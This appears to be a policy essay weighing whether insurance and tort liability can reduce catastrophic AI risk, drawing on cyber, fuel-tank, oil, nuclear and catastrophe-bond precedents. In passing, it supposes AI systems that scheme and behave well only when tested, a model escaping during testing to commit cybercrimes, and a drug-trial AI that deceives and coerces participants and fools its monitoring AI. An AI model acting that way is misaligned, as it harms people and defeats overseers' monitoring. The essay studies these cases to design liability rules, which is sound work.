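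However, a reporting duty only helps with the incidents it covers. A law aimed at disasters would leave companies free to keep ordinary failures secret, and insurers would need records of those failures to price insurance against them.

### Which obstacles return with AI

AI insurance has the same shortage of data, and it may be worse. Companies have few legal duties to report AI failures, and sometimes nobody knows that AI was involved. If a criminal uses a chatbot to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never find out. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are public, frequent and easy to count. Insurers can also test AI systems themselves, as Trout stresses. A test can show how often a model leaks a password when a tester tries to make it, but not how often real attackers will try or what each leak will cost.

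Cyber insurers have to contend with attackers who adapt, but this problem applies only partly to AI, because an AI system can also do damage by mistake. That should make AI failures easier to predict than hacking, but AI systems change so quickly that last year's claims may concern models that few people still use. Trout makes another exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators, which would also be adversaries and could behave well whenever an insurer tested them. Insurers might therefore misjudge the systems that contribute most to uninsurable risk.

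Judging an individual company's AI risk looks harder for insurers than judging its cyber risk. According to CSIS, a 2025 Geneva Association assessment applied nine standard tests of insurability to generative AI, which failed three and was under strain on five more. In CSIS's view, the most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never solved this problem.

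Schwarcz and Wolff add that nobody agrees on how to secure AI systems. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of surveyed companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those companies had no access controls on their AI systems. This could equally support the optimists, because access control is a familiar precaution and an insurer could refuse to cover companies without it. But the figure alone does not prove that access controls prevent breaches, since most of the companies that escaped a breach may also have lacked them. An insurer would need to know how many companies in each group had access controls, and cyber insurers have struggled to build records of this kind.

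AI may also give insurers fewer chances to learn. Cyber insurance eventually became a separate product with dedicated staff. AI claims can fall under many kinds of policy, including general liability, cyber and professional liability, so each insurer may see too few to become expert.

### What insurers can demand without good prices

Cyber insurers' strongest tool has probably been refusing customers, which they can do without an accurate price. Riedenstein reads the same history in the opposite way to Schwarcz and Wolff, arguing that multi-factor authentication became standard because insurers in the 2010s became nervous about risks they couldn't assess. According to Trout, insurers now also agree on requiring endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack.

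Cyber insurance premiums are too small for discounts to pay for much security work. Trout gives a typical range of 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the policy limit, so a 20 per cent discount on $10 million of cover saves $1,000 to $10,000 a year.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers demand such controls but doubt that insurers know which ones matter most or check that customers use them properly. Neither side estimates how many companies would have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway, so insurers' effect on its spread is plausible but unmeasured.

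Trout responds to the problem of checking by arguing that cyber insurers no longer depend on an annual questionnaire. Some now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud companies that already hold much of the information. This would be a real improvement, since a scan can find an old account that somebody forgot. But Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, whose 2021 study of such technology Trout also cites, concluded that its effect on insurers' behaviour was minimal and "largely symbolic". The tools may have improved since then. An AI insurer could do something similar by checking which files an agent can open and whether a person approves its payments. But scanning a customer's systems could not show whether the company that trained the model had tested it for deception.

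Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also thinks that insurers are better judges than auditors whom developers choose and pay, because insurers have their own capital at stake. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks insurers don't care about judging risk well. But Schwarcz and Wolff mostly object that insurers lack the skill, and that competition for customers in a growing market discourages them from paying for it.

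How much an insurer cares about its customers' safety also depends on how much it stands to lose. Trout expects insurers entering a new market to sell small policies and wait for claims to come in. They may charge too little at first, because cheap policies attract customers and so bring in data. This is a sensible way to learn about chatbots that misquote prices, but it gives insurers little reason to study a customer's safety practices in advance.

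The argument that inspection costs more than it saves is strong for a dentist's office buying cyber cover but weak for the largest AI developers. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would cost $9 million a year at a premium of 3 per cent, which could pay for a team of engineers to inspect the company. The insurers would still have to find engineers who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the developers.

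### Charging by sales

Trout argues that even if insurers cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones, crude premiums still work like a tax on scale. This is sound for harms that come from use. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations, halving the number of conversations halves the harm. But the premium may be too small to change how much people use the service. If a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year and pays $9 million for $300 million of cover, the premium is 0.09 per cent of its sales. Adding it to prices would raise a $100 subscription by 9 cents, and almost nobody would cancel over 9 cents.

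The tax works even worse for dangers that arise during training. Two developers might each spend $5 billion training equally capable models. The first sells $10 billion of services a year, and the second has released nothing. An insurer that charges 0.09 per cent of sales collects $9 million from the first and nothing from the second, although a model that escaped from either during testing could do the same damage. The second developer would still pay nothing if it doubled the size of its training run.

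Investors pay for training because they expect sales, so a charge on future sales also makes training less attractive, as Trout could point out. But the effect is small because the charge is small. To take even 5 per cent of the larger developer's sales, the insurer would have to charge $500 million a year. That is more than the policy could ever pay out, so ordinary liability cover could not sustain such a premium.

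A charge on sales might even raise the risk of catastrophe slightly. It makes releasing a model more expensive but doesn't affect private use, so it favours a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research. Outsiders would then have fewer chances to notice the model's faults.

Insurers could charge by a better measure of activity, such as the computing power a developer uses in training or the number of agents it runs internally with access to outside networks. These are almost as easy to count as revenue if the developer reports them honestly. But an insurer will use them only if it expects them to predict claims. If a model escaped from a test and attacked other companies' computers, a liability insurer could have to pay for the resulting lawsuits unless its policy excluded them. An insurer that excludes them has no reason to charge for training.

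### Fuel tanks and oil wells

Neither side in the dispute over cyber insurance compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Economists have made closer comparisons in other industries, where they could count accidents before and after a change in the rules.

The clearest result comes from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into soil and water. Some American states ran public funds to pay for cleaning up leaks. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains that such government programmes don't charge people according to the risk each one poses. The owner of an old, corroded tank may pay no more than the owner of a new one, and so has little reason to replace it.

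Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that fuel tank leaks became more than 20 per cent less frequent when a state abolished its fund and owners moved to private insurance. In one state this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years, which saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks likely to leak, and many did so before they leaked.

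This is strong evidence that premiums can change behaviour when they follow risk, but weaker evidence that insurance makes firms safer than having no insurance would, because the comparison is with a public fund that already covered the owners. Part of the improvement may only have undone the carelessness that the fund had encouraged. The closest parallel in AI is silent cover, and insurers that replaced it with priced cover might achieve a similar improvement.

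They would need similar conditions, though. An insurer can easily find out how old a tank is and what it is made of, and the owner can fix the problem by replacing it. Leaks were also common. If the 3,000 leaks avoided were about a fifth of the total, the state would otherwise have had roughly 15,000 in eight years, enough for an insurer to learn which kinds of tank leaked. Perhaps the closest equivalent in AI is an agent with permission to send money without approval, since an insurer can see the permission and the customer can remove it. A developer's decision to cut short its tests for dangerous behaviour is much harder to see, and insurers have no record of such decisions on a similar scale.

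A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. The law mattered most to small producers, which could otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy, so *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compares how small and large firms responded. The small firms' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some expensive production that may have done more harm than good stopped.

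According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, insurers in Texas set premiums by each company's safety record and its ability to pay for damage, so both past care and wealth lowered a firm's premium. The law also made coverage compulsory, as the textbook remedy for judgment-proof firms requires.

The result probably carries over to small AI companies, which could not pay for a serious accident either. It is much weaker evidence about the largest developers, which could pay for most insurable harms. The shift in production may not carry over at all. Business in Texas moved to companies that polluted less, but in AI it would move to the companies that train the most capable models, whose mistakes could be uninsurable.

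Texas's oil regulator also relies on a crude measure. It requires companies to post bonds, which are financial guarantees, before they start operating, and Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that the amount depends on how many wells a company has. A company that looks after its wells therefore posts the same bond as a neglectful one with the same number. When 31 companies went bankrupt in a single pandemic year, they left many wells unsealed. The head of Commission Shift, a group that follows the regulator, said taxpayers would have to pay to seal them. Charging AI developers by revenue would similarly ignore how careful they are.

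### Drivers who share their data, and drivers who don't

Car insurance has produced evidence in both directions. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied monitoring programmes in which American drivers let their insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. According to Trout, safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became 30 per cent safer still. The 30 per cent improvement matters because it reflects a change in how people drove, not just a difference between those who signed up and those who didn't.

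An AI insurer could similarly charge lower premiums to companies that share their agents' activity logs. If companies responded as drivers do, the careful ones would sign up first and become more careful, while the careless ones would stay away. That would reduce insurable harm, but the developers most likely to cause a catastrophe might not sign up. Requiring monitoring as a condition of cover would reach them only if they needed insurance.

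Without monitoring or good prices, insurance can make people less careful. Trout cites Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's (2004) study of how car insurance and liability laws affect traffic deaths as strong evidence of this moral hazard. The risk of dying in a crash should keep drivers careful even when they are insured. If insurance still made them less careful, it could do the same to a company whose mistakes mainly hurt other people. The two studies are compatible, because an insurer that monitors its customers and rewards safety can make them more careful.

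Research on liability itself is less encouraging for both optimists and sceptics. Some American states let injured drivers claim from their own insurer instead of suing the driver at fault. A 2010 review by RAND researchers found no conclusive evidence that these states had more accidents. If weaker liability makes little difference to how people drive, stronger liability may make little difference too. Companies may respond more than drivers do, because they employ people to calculate such risks.

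### Whether insurance works better on large accidents

Trout also concludes from research on pollution that insurance does more good against large, rare accidents than against small, frequent ones. Trout cites two studies of small, frequent pollution. Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022), in a paper whose title includes "new evidence of moral hazard", found that firms with environmental liability insurance performed worse. Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) found at best a weak improvement from China's pollution liability insurance. Trout gives the direction of these results but not their size. For large, rare accidents, Trout cites oil spills and leaking storage tanks, where insurance appears to reduce accidents.

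If this is right, it weakens the case that insuring ordinary AI harms lowers the risk of catastrophe. Most AI insurance on sale today covers ordinary failures, which are small and frequent. Such cover would do little for safety or would make companies more careless, so there would be no safety benefit to carry over to the catastrophic risks that can't be insured.

But the fuel tank leaks were small accidents. Dividing $400 million by 3,000 leaks gives about $130,000 per leak, and Trout's threshold for a large accident, $100 million, is more than 700 times as much. The leaks were not rare either, in a state that would have had some 15,000 of them in eight years. Two of the four works that Trout cites for large pollution risks are studies of these tanks by Yin, Kunreuther and a third researcher. The other two are a book from 1997 and a theoretical analysis of a whole economy, which does not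 count accidents. The research on pollution therefore does not show that insurance works better on large accidents, and the best-measured success of insurance in this research is with small ones.

Trout gives other reasons for the same conclusion. Insurers pay closer attention to policies with large limits, and an insurer that one accident could bankrupt has its own survival at stake. In an experiment by Jantsje Mol and colleagues (2020), insurance also reduced people's care by a smaller amount when the harm was very unlikely. Trout suggests this may be because people don't think about such risks. If so, insurance did little damage because people were taking little care to begin with, and the result doesn't show that insurance makes people safer.

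A better explanation for the mixed results may be that only some insurers could see precautions and reward them. Insurers of fuel tanks could, as could those that tracked drivers. Where insurance reduced care, insurers may have charged everyone about the same premium. The research Trout cites on Chinese pollution doesn't settle this, because Trout doesn't say how those insurers set their premiums.

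The two explanations lead to different advice about AI. If size matters, insurers should concentrate on the largest accidents they can cover and leave ordinary failures alone. Ordinary cover can make companies safer if visibility matters, but only by improving the precautions that an insurer can check from outside. Businesses that use AI take most of these precautions, such as limiting what an agent can access and setting rules about who approves its actions. Insurers can see far less of how a developer trains its models and decides whether they are safe enough to keep running, so a developer could meet every condition its insurer set for its customer-service agents and still be careless with the next model it trained.

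## The case for covering only the largest insurable losses

Trout proposes to leave chatbot errors and other small failures to the market. The law would instead require a handful of frontier developers to buy very large policies against named disasters, from an insurer that covers nothing else. Premiums on these policies, unlike those on small ones, could pay for inspectors who understand how a developer trains and tests its models. The plan would also reach companies that ordinary business insurance mostly misses.

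To judge any such scheme, Trout first asks how far firms already fall short of the right amount of care, because that gap is the most an insurer could close. Trout then asks whether the insurer has the means and the motive to close it.

### Which accidents leave room for an insurer

To locate the gap, Trout sorts accidents by their size and by whether they hurt the firm's customers or outsiders.

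| | Customers are the victims | Outsiders are the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces a stranger's copyrighted text |
| Large and rare (above $100 million) | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and services fail widely | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

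Trout expects insurers to achieve least with small accidents to customers, because developers already lose business over them. Banks and other cautious businesses hesitate to rely on chatbots that make things up, so a developer that fixed this would win their business. Liability adds little to that incentive, and Trout cites research in which stricter product liability sometimes had little or no effect on safety. Insurance would then do little to improve safety, but it would also create little moral hazard, because an insured developer that let its quality slip would still lose customers.

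Outsiders harmed by an AI system can't respond by cancelling a subscription. The incentive to prevent harm is even weaker when accidents are rare, because a developer that spends heavily to prevent a once-in-fifty-years accident gains nothing over its rivals this year. As evidence that developers neglect rare dangers in particular, Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about the same share wanted more priority overall, but fewer chose "much more". This evidence is weak because the respondents may simply have cared less about bias, and their opinions don't measure what companies spend.

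Trout's distinction between customers and outsiders has better support than the distinction between large and small harms. Private insurers reduced fuel tank leaks, which were small and frequent but harmed outsiders. That success belongs in the table's top right-hand box, where Trout expects only modest gains, which suggests that insuring small harms to outsiders is worth more than Trout thinks. For uninsurable risk, though, both distinctions favour the bottom right-hand box, which covers large harms to outsiders. Nearly all the victims of a societal collapse would be outsiders, and no such collapse has yet happened to make a developer lose customers.

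Business customers are a partial exception, because they often cannot foresee what an AI system will do across a large company. An insurer that stakes its own money on a product can vouch for it more credibly than the seller can. Trout accepts this but notes that start-ups and established insurers already sell such cover, so a legislature has less reason to require it.

### A wide law and a narrow one

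Trout compares two laws that would make insurance compulsory for AI.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | A wide range of harms, mostly small | Specific catastrophes that the law names |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
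| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | Insurers may not exclude infrastructure failure or weapons of mass destruction |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with strong credit ratings, and no captives |

Under the broad law, companies would have little trouble finding an insurer, but the insurers could not afford to inspect them closely. If an insurer spent a twentieth of a $3 million premium on inspecting a customer, that would be $150,000, less than the cost of one good engineer.

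Commercial insurers would almost certainly exclude biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. If the law forbade those exclusions, insurers would study the dangers only a little. One industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best set up a working group, and at worst would give the job to someone already too busy. The largest developers would avoid even this much scrutiny by insuring themselves through captives.

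Trout concludes that the broad law would achieve little or nothing. This probably understates its effect on ordinary harms, because the law would push insurers to replace silent cover with priced cover. But the conclusion seems right for uninsurable risk, because most policyholders would be businesses that do not train frontier models, and the developers that do would be insuring themselves.

The narrow law would set limits far above the $500 million or so at which Trout expects insurers to stop, so the legislature would have to create an insurer. Trout prefers a mutual that the developers own together. The alternative is a joint underwriting association, a pool in which the government makes insurance companies share a risk that none of them wants. Trout expects the pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents than a mutual would, and proposes that the government threaten to create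 it if developers fail to form a mutual.

In a mutual, unlike a captive, members pay for each other's mistakes. If Google's premiums helped pay for an accident at OpenAI, Google would want OpenAI to be careful, and its engineers would know what to look for. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators lend staff for inspections. Either kind of insurer would be a monopoly, which Trout considers an advantage. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays for safety research may lose a customer it has made safer to a rival that offers a lower premium. A monopolist keeps the customer and the saving.

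The premiums would be enough to fund serious inspection. Even at 6 per cent, the lowest rate that insurers mentioned to Trout for such cover, five developers with $2 billion policies would pay $600 million a year in total. A twentieth of that would employ sixty engineers at half a million dollars each. Because the policies would cover harm from a model that escaped during testing, the inspectors would also have a reason to look at unreleased models.

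However, five members are too few to spread the risk. A single $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million, and because developers train their models in similar ways, a shared flaw could cause several claims at once. The mutual would be closer to a pact between rivals than to a normal insurer, and it could go wrong if the members agreed not to examine one another too closely.

Trout sees a related danger in negligence law. Courts usually decide whether a firm was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry would owe less if everyone's standards stayed low. It might therefore resist an expensive improvement by one firm that made the others look careless. This is one reason Trout wants developers to be liable without proof of fault.

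The premium also seems unlikely to change developers' behaviour much. Trout argues that having too few assets is not the main problem. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash against an accident, and expects the answer to be no. But people who would ignore a $20 billion reserve might also ignore a $200 million premium. They could not ignore losing their cover, because under a compulsory scheme a developer without cover could not legally operate. The insurer's main power would then be much like a regulator's power to withdraw a licence, and it would come from the legislature. Trout argues that an insurer should have this power because nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the developers, where a mutual could borrow it but a government agency would struggle to hire it.

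The mutual's best claim to reduce uninsurable risk is that its members could vote on each other's conduct, which doesn't depend on premiums. Trout thinks this would help counter what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten well-meaning developers each judge whether a new system is safe to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40 per cent. A warning from nine worried rivals would be as useful against a $10 trillion disaster as against a $1 billion one. But it would be difficult to get competitors to show each other unreleased models, and the nearest precedent is an industry whose members did not compete for sales in the same way.

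### Three Mile Island and its insurers

The model for a law covering only the largest insurable losses is American nuclear power. Insurers would not cover the first commercial reactors, so the government made insurance compulsory and promised to pay part of the larger losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommended the same legal arrangement for AI catastrophes, under which the developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap.

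American Nuclear Insurers, an investor-owned company that covers only the nuclear industry, sells the compulsory liability cover. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on its inspection score. Cyber insurers have never tailored premiums so closely to individual customers.

Nuclear insurers also forecast accidents well. Their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years implies one every four years in a country with 100 reactors, while the government's estimate implies one every 200 years.

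But a good forecast doesn't prevent an accident. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, although American Nuclear Insurers already covered its operator. If the insurers believed their own estimate, they had reason to press for more care beforehand. Trout accepts that the sceptics have a point but adds that nobody knows how many such accidents there would have been without the insurer.

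In 1975 Congress made every nuclear operator liable for a share of the costs of a major accident at any other operator's plant, payable after the accident. That should have given operators a reason to watch each other, but they did not set up an effective body to do so until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout infers that a bill that comes only after a disaster is too weak an incentive. But four years is a short time to build such a body, and the accident itself may have been the stronger incentive. Trout reports that other operators pressed Three Mile Island's owner to settle a lawsuit against the reactor's manufacturer because the evidence was embarrassing the whole industry.

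The operators then founded two organisations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, requires its policyholders to belong to the institute and now considers the institute's inspections when it sets premiums. Trout, drawing mainly on work by Joseph Rees and John Gudgel, describes the result as unusually effective industry self-regulation.

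American Nuclear Insurers covered plants before and after the 1979 accident, so its presence alone cannot explain an improvement that followed. Several things changed at about the same time: the operators were frightened, the institute began its inspections, the mutual tied cover to membership, and the federal regulator became stricter. Nobody can compare insured plants with similar uninsured ones, because the law requires cover, whereas the Texas oil study could compare firms that the new insurance rule affected strongly with firms it hardly affected.

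Even the institute's most striking success involved the government. It once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sharing warnings the utility had ignored with the company's board and with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. Trout considers that power and the constant threat of tighter rules a crucial part of the system. The nuclear case is therefore decent evidence for combining peer inspection, a mutual insurer and a strong regulator, but weak evidence for insurance without the regulator.

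AI developers have no regulator of this kind. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) write that the release of Anthropic's Mythos led even some opponents of regulation in Washington to consider government approval for frontier models. Developers have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout says it has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear institute.

Nuclear operators also have a reason to be careful even without insurance, because a meltdown destroys a valuable plant, whereas an AI developer still has its model after the model causes a disaster. And the nuclear industry reformed itself after an accident that killed no one. If an AI industry also needed a disaster before it built such institutions, the first disaster would have to be survivable.

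### Borrowing the money from investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using catastrophe bonds to cover AI disasters without having to persuade insurers to take part. Reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) already use these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets and pays them a high rate of interest each year. If a disaster covered by the contract happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

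In the AI version, the developer would pay the coupon. Victims would not depend on an insurer's ability to pay, because the money would already be there. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year, as they would if there were a one-in-fifty chance of losing all of it. Because that figure is uncertain, they would also want extra compensation, which the proposal puts at four to six times the expected loss. The coupon is the sum of the expected loss and this extra compensation.

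- With a multiple of four, it is 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10 per cent.
- With a multiple of six, it is 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14 per cent.

If five developers each spent $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $500 million of collateral at a coupon of 10 per cent, or about $350 million at 14 per cent. AI Frontiers considers this a minimum, and thinks that legal requirements and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

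The starting figure is for the whole industry. Divided equally, it comes to $70 million to $100 million per developer, no more than the limit in the broad mandate that Trout thinks would achieve little. The bonds would at least target frontier developers and extreme events. But most of the coupon would compensate investors for uncertainty, since at most a fifth of it corresponds to expected losses.

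The proposal would reward safety by adding a surcharge to each developer's coupon, based on a Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices, much as credit agencies rate borrowers. If the safest developer paid 10 per cent and the least safe paid 14 per cent, each on $100 million of collateral, the least safe would pay an extra $4 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. If the market grew to $5 billion, the difference would be $40 million, still less than 1 per cent of that spending.

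The contract would also have to define a disaster. A payout based on a court's award would match the actual damage but might take years. One triggered by a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be fast, but the event would have to reliably indicate a catastrophe. A third kind would pay when losses across the industry passed a threshold. That would avoid arguments over whose model was to blame, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless developer's failures. Under the proposed mixture, a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it.

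Investors might be reluctant to buy the bonds, because an AI disaster would probably also bring down their technology shares. They could protect themselves by betting against those shares. AI Frontiers argues that even a bond nobody would buy at a plausible price would provide useful information, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. The lack of buyers could also mean that investors distrusted the index or did not understand the contract.

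AI Frontiers claims that the bonds would make extinction-level disasters less likely, as well as the catastrophes they cover, but the way the bonds work gives little support to this claim. An investor with $1 million in a bond loses $1 million whether the disaster costs $1 billion or kills everyone, and if it kills everyone, the investor would have no use for the money anyway. So investors would not demand more interest from a developer whose models were more likely to cause extinction, unless those models were also more likely to cause a smaller disaster first.

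The index is a better argument. The proposal would build it partly on the work of METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute, which test models for dangerous capabilities and for whether they behave as their developers intend. A developer that improved its score on such tests might well lower the risk of extinction. However, that effect would come from what the assessors measured and how much developers cared about their scores. A law that required the audits and published the scores could do much the same without a bond. Investors might even weaken the index over time, since they gain nothing from tests that don't help predict payouts.

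### Losses above the limit

A $2 billion policy and a $500 million bond both distort the risk holder's view of which precautions matter. Suppose an insurer with a $2 billion limit can require a developer to adopt one of two precautions that cost the same. One reduces the yearly chance of a $2 billion cyber accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The other removes a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a collapse that would cost $10 trillion.

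| | Cyber precaution | Collapse precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented each year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Expected saving with a $2 billion policy | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Expected saving with a $500 million bond | $5 million | $50,000 |

The second precaution does 50 times as much good, but the insurer saves 100 times as much from the first. The insurer and the bond's investors would therefore both prefer the first. Solvency rules would not correct this preference. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable risks with 99.5 per cent confidence, which means planning for about the worst year in 200. An event that the insurer expects once in 10,000 years barely affects that calculation, and the policy limit caps what the insurer would pay for it anyway.

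The limit also changes which precautions an insurer prefers. An insurer saves money when a developer makes a large accident less likely. It saves nothing when the developer stops a $3 billion accident from growing into a $300 billion one, because it owes its full $2 billion either way. Plans for shutting down a spreading system, or for warning other companies about it, would therefore be worth less to the insurer than to everyone else. A rich developer would have some reason to make such plans, because it would have to pay for damage above the limit, but only up to the value of its own assets.

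Trout replies to part of this by arguing that beyond some level of damage, a larger liability would probably not make a developer more careful, because the developer would already be taking every precaution it could. In the 2024 paper, Trout suggests that raising the cap on liability far above $200 billion would only reduce how much AI companies do. This is plausible, but a $2 billion policy covers only a hundredth of that amount, and Trout gives no evidence for the $200 billion figure. People worried about extinction may also want companies to do less. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of system safe, the only useful precaution is to build fewer of them or to wait.

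The government could cover the layer above the limit, as it does for terrorism. Under a law passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the Treasury pays most of the losses beyond a threshold. It later recovers some or all of this money through surcharges on commercial premiums. Trout criticises the terrorism and nuclear schemes for charging roughly flat rates, which give nobody a reason to be safer, and cites evidence that the terrorism scheme has made insurers less careful. Trout's proposed government insurer for AI would have to vary its premiums with each developer's risk, which neither scheme has done.

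Carpenter and colleagues also want to copy the terrorism scheme's annual exercise, in which the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and makes insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and the Treasury has compelled all but the smallest insurers to take part since 2017. The researchers think a similar exercise for AI would give governments and insurers practice and data they now lack.

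Covering only the largest insurable losses would help with the worst surprises. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about, even when they are unsure of the odds, and badly with dangers they have overlooked. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not modelled them and suffered heavy losses. If a law names the catastrophes a policy must cover, insurers will study those and may ignore the others.

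But the Treasury's exercise estimates only how much an attack would cost if it happened, and a premium also depends on how likely the attack is. For one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants that released a lot of radioactive material, the estimated loss was more than $240 billion, or 120 times a $2 billion limit. That figure would help a government decide how much money to set aside, but it would not show which of two AI developers was more likely to cause the loss.

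One way to charge developers for dangers above the insurer's limit is to make them pay before the damage is large. The 2024 paper would apply its special liability to events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have caused" them, and a bond that paid out when a system gained unauthorised access to resources would work similarly. A developer could then owe money for an escape that did little harm, which would give its insurer a reason to prevent escapes in general, including those that would have caused losses far above its limit. A court or contract would still have to base the amount owed on the harm that nearly happened, because payment for the actual damage from a harmless escape would be close to zero.

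## The case for charging catastrophic risk to near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil sets out how a court could put a figure on harm that nearly happened. He starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which repay victims for what they lost. A developer that faces only those damages has good reason to prevent the accidents it could pay for, but much less reason to prevent larger ones.

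Weil would have courts collect for the rest early. When an AI system does moderate harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would add punitive damages to match the larger risk. Developers would also have to insure against such awards, so they would start paying when they deployed a risky system, before any lawsuit.

The plan needs one more change in the law, because courts can't award damages of any kind unless the developer is liable. A victim today usually has to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) argues that this will often be impossible, because not building the system doesn't count as a precaution under current law. Weil therefore wants liability without proof of fault, which the law already applies to unusually dangerous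 activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*).

### The drug trial

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining instead of reporting the problem. It also fools a weaker, more trusted AI that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million.

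The system could have done much worse. Perhaps it cared about nothing beyond this trial, or didn't plan far enough ahead to behave well until it had a chance to do something more ambitious. The people who deployed it probably couldn't have known that beforehand. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is:

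0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Shared among 100 victims, that is $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

The amount makes sense if we imagine 500 developers taking the same risk. On average, one of them would cause the $1 trillion catastrophe and be unable to pay for it. But 500 awards of $2 billion add up to $1 trillion, so the developers as a group would pay for the risk they had created. Almost all the money would come from developers that had not caused a catastrophe. The awards reach that total only if every developer has a smaller accident that brings it to court.

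### How the formula divides the bill

Dividing the $2 billion is easy when all the victims suffered the same injury. For other cases, Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one victim receives.
- N is the total expected harm too large for anyone to pay for, judged as of the time the developer trained or deployed the system. In the drug trial it is $2 billion.
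- CP is that victim's compensatory damages, here $100,000.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct, here $10 million.
- EP is the elasticity of uninsurable risk with respect to that victim's injury.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

Elasticity is again the percentage fall in uninsurable risk for each one per cent fall in an injury, so precautions that halve an injury and cut uninsurable risk by 10 per cent have an elasticity of 0.2. All the injuries in the drug trial have the same cause, so EP equals EA, and S is $2 billion × 1/100 × 1, or $20 million.

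The last term increases the award for faults with a higher elasticity. As an invented example, suppose instead that deception injured only 50 of the participants, and that the system harmed the other 50 by mixing up their dosage records. If the elasticity is 0.5 for deception and 0.1 for the clerical errors, the average is 0.3. Each deceived participant would receive $2 billion × 1/100 × 0.5/0.3, or about $33 million, and each victim of a clerical error about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but developers would have more reason to prevent the deception, the more worrying of the two faults.

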